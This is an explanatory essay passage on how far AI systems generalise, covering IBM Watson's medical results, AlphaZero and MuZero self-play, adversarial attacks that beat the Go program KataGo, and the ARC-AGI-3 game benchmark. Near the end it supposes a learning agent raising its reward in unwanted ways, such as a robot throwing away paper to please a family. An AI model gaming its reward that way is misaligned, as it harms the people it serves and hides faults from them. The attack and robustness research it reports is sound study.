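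The team's remedy, WatsonPaths, splits a case into separate findings and asks Watson short questions about them. It links the answers in a graph and calculates which conclusion the graph best supports. The researchers tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam material, leaving out questions that required images. Guessing would have scored about 19.8 percent, and a simple search program scored 30.6 percent. Watson, already adapted to medicine, scored 42.0 percent, and WatsonPaths scored 48.0 percent. On the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, Watson scored 53.8 percent and WatsonPaths 64.1 percent. Breaking up the cases helped, but the scores were still modest for a system built on the one that had beaten two quiz champions six years earlier.

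*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) had described how much work each new field would take. Engineers train and run the system, experts in the field check its answers and evidence, and researchers group the errors and invent algorithms to fix the most damaging ones. They then repeat the cycle. Inventing algorithms was the most expensive part, but Ferrucci and Brown expected to need less of it as IBM built up tools in each field. Their method could move to a new field, but only with new data, new expert judgement and some new research.

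### Watson for Oncology and MD Anderson

In February 2013, IBM announced that Watson's first commercial use would be in lung cancer treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to the encyclopedia article *IBM Watson*. The company was aiming at a few types of cancer rather than general practice. Someone who worked on the medical training told IEEE Spectrum, in *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, that it was "nothing close to a plug and play".

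Hospitals around the world later bought Watson for Oncology, which sorted the treatments for a patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering helped IBM train it for more than four years, drawing on American guidelines and their own experience. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that the software's recommendations rested "exclusively on training" and not on its own insights from the medical data. It was closer to Deep Blue than to the quiz machine in that experts had supplied the judgement it applied.

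MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate adviser, starting with leukaemia. The hospital shelved the project in 2016 after spending more than $62 million, and never put the adviser into routine use. University of Texas auditors criticised how the hospital had bought and paid for the work, but expressly gave no opinion on the system's scientific merits. MD Anderson had changed its electronic record system during the project, and the adviser did not work with the new one.

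### Agreement with tumour boards

Most studies of Watson for Oncology counted how often its advice matched the decision of the treating doctors or of a tumour board, a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists decide how to treat each patient. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled the results for 1,807 patients and found agreement in 81.5 percent of cases, counting a match with either of Watson's top two categories, "recommended" and "for consideration". In the 1,738 cases with full details, 55 percent of the boards' choices were treatments that Watson recommended, and another 29 percent were ones it listed only for consideration.

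Such averages can hide large differences between studies. Zhou and colleagues report the lowest agreement for gastric cancer, at 57.9 percent (62 of 107 patients), but that figure combines only two studies. Watson agreed with the doctors on 57 of 65 patients in the South Korean study, by Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), and on 5 of 42 in the Chinese one.

Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and found rates from 23.2 to 95.8 percent. Rates for the same disease also differ between countries. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports breast cancer rates of 93 percent in India, 79 percent in China and 76 percent in Thailand.

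Much of the variation comes from which drugs doctors can prescribe and patients can afford. In one Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, agreement was only 27.5 percent, and about 40 percent of the disagreements arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that China had not yet approved. Guidelines also differ, and Chinese and American doctors use different surgery and drug treatments for stomach cancer. Their practices are more similar for colon cancer, where agreement is higher. In a Chinese study of lung cancer, the researchers estimated that adding two treatments commonly used locally to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8 to 93.2 percent.

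Medical practice also changes over time. South Korea's health insurance began to pay for biologic drugs, a newer type of treatment, for advanced colorectal cancer, and doctors adopted them. The version of Watson in the study had no way to detect this change and still recommended the older chemotherapy over biologics, so its agreement with the doctors fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent.

Other disagreements concerned individual patients. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy for a lung cancer patient who also had active tuberculosis. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first, because the standard treatment could have made it spread fatally. In several of the studies, Watson and the doctors also agreed less often about older patients, perhaps because doctors more often depart from guidelines when a patient is frail.

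Even perfect agreement would not show that Watson helped anyone. A board can be wrong, and a system that always repeats its decisions adds nothing. To measure benefit, researchers would have to assign patients at random to doctors with or without Watson and compare their outcomes. None of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled was a randomised trial. Scientific American noted that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the product affected doctors and patients. IBM did take part in agreement studies, including a Thai one by Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) that IBM employees co-wrote.

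Some researchers did look at survival. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that stomach cancer patients in China whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Watson's advice may not explain the difference, because patients who are too ill for standard treatment are less likely to receive what Watson recommends and more likely to die early whatever they receive. Wu and colleagues raise this problem about a study of colorectal cancer, in which advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and shorter survival.

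An American study in the same review came closer to measuring Watson's effect on doctors. Oncologists new to breast cancer chose treatments that Watson supported in 62.5 percent of cases without its help and 87.9 percent with it. Breast cancer experts stayed at 80.8 percent. The inexperienced doctors evidently followed the advice, which brought them up to the experts' level of agreement with Watson, but the study did not test whether their patients did better.

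### Why the business failed

In 2022 IBM sold much of Watson Health, its medical division, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The sale alone is weak evidence about the technology, since companies sell divisions for many reasons. IBM had made commercial mistakes, above all marketing the cancer product hard before it had evidence of benefit. At MD Anderson, purchasing and the switch to a new records system caused problems that better algorithms would not have solved.

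Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of simpler programs that follow decision trees based on clinical guidelines, such as OncoDoc2 in France and Oncoguide in the Netherlands. In seven of the eight, the programs' recommendations matched the doctors' in 81 to 99 percent of cases. High agreement evidently required rules that suited the place, but not advanced language processing. Researchers tested most of these programs in the countries where they were developed, whereas IBM was selling hospitals in Asia a program based on the judgement of one New York hospital.

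That was a commercial choice, but it had a technical cause. Watson for Oncology couldn't learn a new hospital's practice by itself, so every adaptation and update took scarce experts' time. Medical software had this problem long before Watson. Lally and colleagues mention a 1972 program that diagnosed abdominal pain about as well as experienced clinicians at the Leeds hospital where its developers worked, but did not adapt successfully to other hospitals. The technical limit seems the more basic cause of Watson's failure, because it made expansion expensive, and IBM then promised in its marketing what it could not cheaply deliver.

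### Language models on examinations and in clinics

Language models remove part of this expense, since one general model can attempt medical questions without engineers first building a medical version. Wu and colleagues found fifteen studies that compared such models with tumour boards. Agreement ranged from 16 percent for ChatGPT-3.5 on ten breast cancer cases to 93 percent for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 171 prostate cancer cases. Ten of the fifteen studies had 30 patients or fewer, and developers have since replaced all the models with stronger ones. The results also depended on the wording of the prompts, and some models produced plausible but false information.

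On written cases, models had gone far beyond Watson by 2025. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the same kind of case that Watson's trainers had hoped to use. The system had to request each piece of information and order tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's software, using OpenAI's o3 model, was right in up to 85.5 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a group of practising doctors. The doctors had to work without the books, colleagues and internet they could normally consult, so the gap overstates the system's advantage over ordinary practice.

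A model can also perform much worse when ordinary people use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of medical situations. Some participants had help from one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants using the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than those without them. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but an examination score would not measure this.

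Results were more encouraging when the users were clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that checked their notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. The clinics had to coach staff to act on the warnings, and OpenAI took part in the study. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how patients said they felt afterwards.

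## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero: what self-play learns and what carries over

Deep Blue's engineers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, and Watson learned from questions that people had already answered. Google's AI company DeepMind built board-game programs that needed neither, because they produced their own training examples by self-play, or playing games against themselves.

AlphaGo, the first of these programs, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of roughly 300 possible moves per position, about ten times as many as in chess. Programmers also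 struggled to write an evaluation function for Go. From 2006 they had a better search method, Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines and skips others. Plaat recalls that it made Go programs much stronger, but that they then remained strong amateurs for years. Experts thought a program of grandmaster strength was at least a decade away.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has a simpler design than AlphaGo. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, which ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

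Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Every simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves through the tree of positions examined so far until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages the result into the value of each move that led there. At every step it follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

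Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, rescaled to run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reused AlphaZero's constants for board games in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. They give k as 1.25 + log((N + 19,653)/19,652), which stays close to 1.25 in a search of this size.

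Suppose the search has run 100 simulations in a position with three moves:

| Move | Average value Q | Network's probability P | Simulations n | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.088 | 0.688 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.145 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.418 | 0.768 |

The next simulation tries C, even though C has the lowest average value and the network gives it the lowest probability, because five simulations are too few to rule it out. If the new simulation returns a value of 0.05, C's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.660, and the search tries B next.

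When the search is over, the program picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. If it had stopped at the counts in the table, the shares would have been 70, 25 and 5 percent. The program stores these shares, written π, and plays on to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result z. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

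The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player to move won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises any gap between the network's probabilities and the search's shares. With the numbers above it is 0.87, and it reaches its minimum, 0.75, when the network gives 70, 25 and 5 percent. The third term, scaled by a small constant c, keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

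Because the search looks ahead, the shares it gives to each move are usually a better guide than the network's first guess. Training moves the guess towards those shares, so the next search starts from a better guess. The rules determine the result of every game, which provides an outside check on how good the play was. Without such a check, the process could go in circles.

For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program of Deep Blue's type, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues think it could search so few positions partly because it averages their evaluations. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Alpha-beta search tends to carry the largest error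 through to the final decision, while averaging partly cancels the errors out.

### What DeepMind took away

AlphaGo first learned from millions of moves by human players, then played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days to reach the strength of the version that beat Lee, and went on to beat AlphaGo 100–0.

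AlphaGo Zero still contained design choices that suited only Go. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so the engineers had turned each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work for chess, because a pawn moves in only one direction. AlphaZero didn't use this method, and it allowed for draws. It used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), except that the engineers scaled the random variation in its choice of moves to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

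MuZero, the system Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, also did without the supplied rules. AlphaZero's search had used them to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero used a learned model for all three. One part of the model turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible action and computes a new list, together with any points gained. A third estimates the best moves and the final result. MuZero trains the model only to predict points, moves and results, so its numbers need not describe the board in a way a person could read.

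| System | What it learned from | What the engineers still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, then self-play | Rules, tree search, features designed for Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play | Rules, tree search, the symmetries of the Go board |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play | Rules, tree search, an encoding of each game's board and moves |
| MuZero (2019) | Self-play or, in video games, its own play | Tree search, the encoding, the game itself with its score, the legal moves in the current position |

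MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned to play 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for the best earlier program. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and reached 731 percent.

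MuZero's learned model was less useful in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it searched up to a hundred times longer than it had in training. In Atari, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be because the model was less accurate. The model also assumed that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

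MuZero's design included some knowledge of the rules. The engineers knew that a chess game can be drawn because of what happened many moves earlier, so they gave MuZero the last 100 positions, rather than the eight AlphaZero received, to let it predict draws correctly.

### The method and the trained network

Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess network has outputs for 4,672 possible moves and the Go network for 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The chess network therefore has no outputs for Go moves. The training method carried over from Go to chess, but it needed a new rulebook, a new encoding and tens of millions of new games. This is real progress, because Deep Blue's engineers would have needed years to switch to another game, but no trained network had adapted to a game it wasn't trained on.

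DeepMind later applied the method to mathematics by turning problems into games. AlphaTensor (2022), which builds on AlphaZero, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). It played a single-player game in which it lost a point for every multiplication. For 4-by-4 matrices in a form of arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best known. AlphaProof (2024) searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problems that it generated itself, so its weights changed as it worked.

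AlphaEvolve (2025) still uses an automatic score but not self-play. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system builds on the versions that score best. All three systems depend on a computer being able to check each attempt without error and with little computation.

### Changing the game a little

One of DeepMind's first Atari programs learned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Lyre describes how the program discovered a trick well known to players, which is to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it knocks out many bricks at once. A person who plays like this evidently understands something about balls and walls. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) tested whether a later program of the same general kind did too. They trained it on normal Breakout, then moved the paddle slightly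 higher or placed an obstacle in the middle of the screen. The program's scores fell sharply, although a person would hardly notice the first change.

The paddle was always at the same height during training, so the program did not need to learn that the height could vary. Training on varied screens can help, but somebody has to think of the variations in advance.

The multiplayer video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II were a harder test, because players act simultaneously and can't see everything. OpenAI Five, the Dota program that Chollet criticised, played with a limited set of characters. Canaan and colleagues add that it also had a better view of the game, because it received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, while a person has to click on each unit to see them. OpenAI had simplified the game further in an earlier phase, for instance by making the couriers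 that carry players' equipment invulnerable. OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions before OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018, and an improved version beat the world champions in April 2019. In four days of public play, it won 99.4 percent of its competitive games, although one human team beat it ten times in a row.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, beat two professionals in private matches where it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game also hides from human players. DeepMind then required it to move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live game to one of the same professionals. One game is too little evidence that the camera caused the loss, and later in 2019 a version with a camera reached the game's top league. Canaan and colleagues think that no match between a person and a program can be completely fair, because they differ in too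 many ways. The matches still show that learning through play can work with hidden information, though DeepMind had to change its method. AlphaStar started by learning from human games and did not use tree search.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo under the normal rules of Go. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

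The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a large ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

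More search helps KataGo only somewhat. At 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any person, the adversary won 97.3 percent of games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the trick against several other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary itself won only 6.1 percent of games against one of these programs, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against another, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine understood why the trick works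 and could apply it to an unfamiliar opponent, whereas what the adversary had learned was much more specific to KataGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest with later versions:

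| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, adversary retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | Ring, new variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Ring, larger | 65,536 | 56% |

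In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the new ring attack beat the December 2023 version in 27 percent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences that were more thorough. In one, a version of KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, using less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, found another form of the ring and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

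The other defence changed the type of network. The Go programs known to be vulnerable all used convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program from a transformer, the type of network behind language models. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program came close to superhuman strength but still lost to the original attack. The team now suspects that self-play causes the weakness. A program whose opponents all judge positions exactly as it does may never meet one that exploits its mistakes.

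A novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation. KataGo practised on many examples and failed again when the ring was bigger or the stones inside it were arranged differently. It also could not learn from its defeats during a match, because its weights were frozen, whereas a person who had lost three times to the same trick would start to look out for it. People presumably have blind spots in Go as well, but nobody has trained an adversary on millions of games against a grandmaster who never adapted.

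### How far learning from experience can go

DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treats a mind's abilities as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaZero's programmers gave it tree search, a network structured to suit a grid, and the complete rules of its game. Marcus observed that this made it more dependent on built-in Go knowledge than people are, since nobody is born knowing the size of the board. A person can also play on a smaller board or try to lose on purpose without relearning the game.

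He concluded that the method would probably work for other games with two opposing players, full information, no chance and a fixed set of moves, but less and less well as problems differed more from such games. He thought language, social life and three-dimensional space would each need its own built-in machinery.

Some of his expectations have not held up. He thought that a system able to play both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than DeepMind had used for either. A year later, MuZero played both with one algorithm and without being given the rules, though it kept the tree search. He also said he would be astonished if a Go program did as well without convolution or a substitute for it, given similar training. The transformer of Tseng and colleagues reached professional level, which weakens his point but does not settle it, because it is hard to say what counts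 as "similar training". His view on transfer has held up better, since MuZero's chess weights are as useless for Go as AlphaZero's were.

In their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), expect more from experience than Marcus does, though they are not replying to him. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and Silver and Sutton think this source is running out and cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that act in the world for months or years and learn from the consequences. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and produced a hundred million more by trial and error in Lean.

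In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton admit that the game-playing programs never made the move from closed problems with one exact reward to a world with many vague ones. They propose taking rewards from measurements. An agent that helps someone get fit could use heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and one that teaches Spanish could use exam results. A second network would combine such measurements into a score, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct how it combines them. Silver and Sutton also want people to judge results instead of plans, for example by tasting a cake instead of reading the recipe.

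This is a better answer than a fixed formula, and it meets part of Marcus's objection, because a general method could learn new tasks without new rules from an engineer. But a step count is a much looser measure of fitness than the final position is of who won a game of Go. A learner that is good at raising its score will also find ways to raise it that nobody wanted. KataGo had an exact score and millions of games, and it still learned to misjudge when a ring of stones is safe. An agent in the real world would have far fewer trials, since each takes real time, and both what it learns and what its score measures could be wrong.

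Users can correct only the faults they notice. Suppose a robot clears the kitchen table every evening and learns from whether the family seems pleased. The family likes a bare table, so the robot learns to throw away loose paper. A week later somebody looks for a receipt and is displeased, but by then the family has praised the habit for seven evenings.

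## ARC-AGI-3: language models in games they have never seen

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) made up of small video games that the player has never seen. The player gets no practice, whereas the Go and chess programs played millions of practice games before they met an opponent. The benchmark applies a distinction that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, draws between having a skill and acquiring one.

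The two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks used static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. Language models eventually became very good at this, but ARC Prize believes they had trained on many similar puzzles. As evidence, its technical paper on the new benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3 matched colours to numbers in its reasoning exactly as the puzzles' data files do, although the testers' instructions did not say which number stood for which colour.

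### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the launch tests, the model was told only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to submit its next action.

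In one game, cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on ideas that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, things fall, and some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

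The ARC-AGI-3 games are closed environments with a short list of actions and fixed rules that the player has to discover. MuZero also learned rules it wasn't given, but it used 20 billion frames of each Atari game to do so. ARC Prize stops a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person.

ARC Prize built 135 games. It published 25 and keeps the rest private, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The scores below come from the 55 games for commercial models unless the text mentions the public games. Scores on the public games are easy to inflate, and ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying recorded human games.

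### The human baseline

ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public, by the technical paper's count, to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person played about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt at each, and earned an extra $5 for every game solved. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. According to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all 10 people who tried the public game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

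For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. If an even number finished, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values. It had originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky run could then distort the comparison. If a model finishes the level in a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 18, 24, 31 and 60 actions, so h is 24. A model that needs 40 actions scores (24/40)² = 0.36, or 36 percent. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty.

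Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and add up to 15. If the model in the example matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs 40 actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.36)/15, or about 50 percent. It could not have scored more than 10/15 without finishing the fifth level, however efficiently it played the other four. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

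Squaring the ratio penalises programs that succeed by trying everything. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program learned to predict which actions would change the screen and then explored as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58 percent on a few hidden games. The best language models scored well below that when the full benchmark launched, though they were tested on a different set of games.

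momom2, a pseudonymous critic on an internet forum, objects that the scoring guarantees high scores for people and punishes anything slightly worse. The point about people is fair, since the median leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. But harsh scoring can't explain the results of the first language models. A model that finished every level with five times the baseline number of actions would still score 4 percent, and they scored far less.

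### From half a percent to 100 percent

| Model | Developer | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | OpenAI | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | OpenAI | September 2026 | 99.9% |

In March, the other companies' best models scored between 0.10 and 0.40 percent. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the next versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also stayed below half a percent, and that Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that when Opus 5 set its record, it also completed five public games that no model had beaten.

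Other companies soon followed Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 percent in October. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100.00 percent. The choice of harness can change a score by dozens of points, so these results don't prove that any of these models would beat Astra's 62.7 percent on the Standard harness.

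Many smaller models still score close to zero. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves 81.7 percent of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scores 2.55 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 4 Argon is only about ten points better on the puzzles but about 95 points better on the games. Skill at finding a rule from examples evidently carries over poorly to finding rules by acting.

### How the early models failed

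GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize then studied 160 replays of the two models on the public games, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several ways they went wrong.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, the painting game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never combined these facts into a plan to copy the pattern by turning the container and then dipping it.

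The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played a game called ls20 as if it were Breakout, and in other cases the models mistook a game for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They based a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance and wasted actions testing that theory.

Models sometimes finished a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level was easy enough to finish anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus 4.7 kept its theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered.

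ARC Prize noticed that Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on one theory and act on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to stick to it. In the game ar25, it recognised that movements were mirrored, but then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then had a person check the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from separate runs because the normal test did not return its reasoning.

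### Harnesses built for the games

Before the launch, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around existing models. A team at Duke University let the model write and run Python code to search its record of past moves, because a long series of 64-by-64 grids soon exceeds the amount of text a model can handle at once. With this harness, the model solved the three public games the team worked with in about as many actions as people needed.

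ARC Prize then tried the harness on public games that the team had not seen. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with the harness. On bp35, it scored 0 percent with or without it. ARC Prize concludes that a harness designed around some games does not help with others. But neither game was among the three the team had worked with, so the results show only that the harness helped with one new game and not with another. Bp35 was also harder for people, as 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87.

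Opus 4.6 played tr87 almost perfectly with the harness, so it could evidently read the grid and submit valid moves. This rules out an inability to do either as an explanation of the early failures.

Engineers later raised scores much further with harnesses. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3 percent on the public games in ARC Prize's own test and 85.1 percent in NVIDIA's harness. NVIDIA instructed the model to write a program that predicts the next state of the game after each action. If a prediction was wrong, the model corrected the program. Once the program was reliable, the model used it to search for a winning sequence of moves before playing them. The program is the kind of simulator Deep Blue used, except that the model wrote it while playing. However, NVIDIA's engineers came up with the idea of writing one.

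ARC Prize leaves such scores off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it for the test. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), another study of programs written during play, repeats ARC Prize's warning against treating self-reported scores on the public games as progress towards general intelligence.

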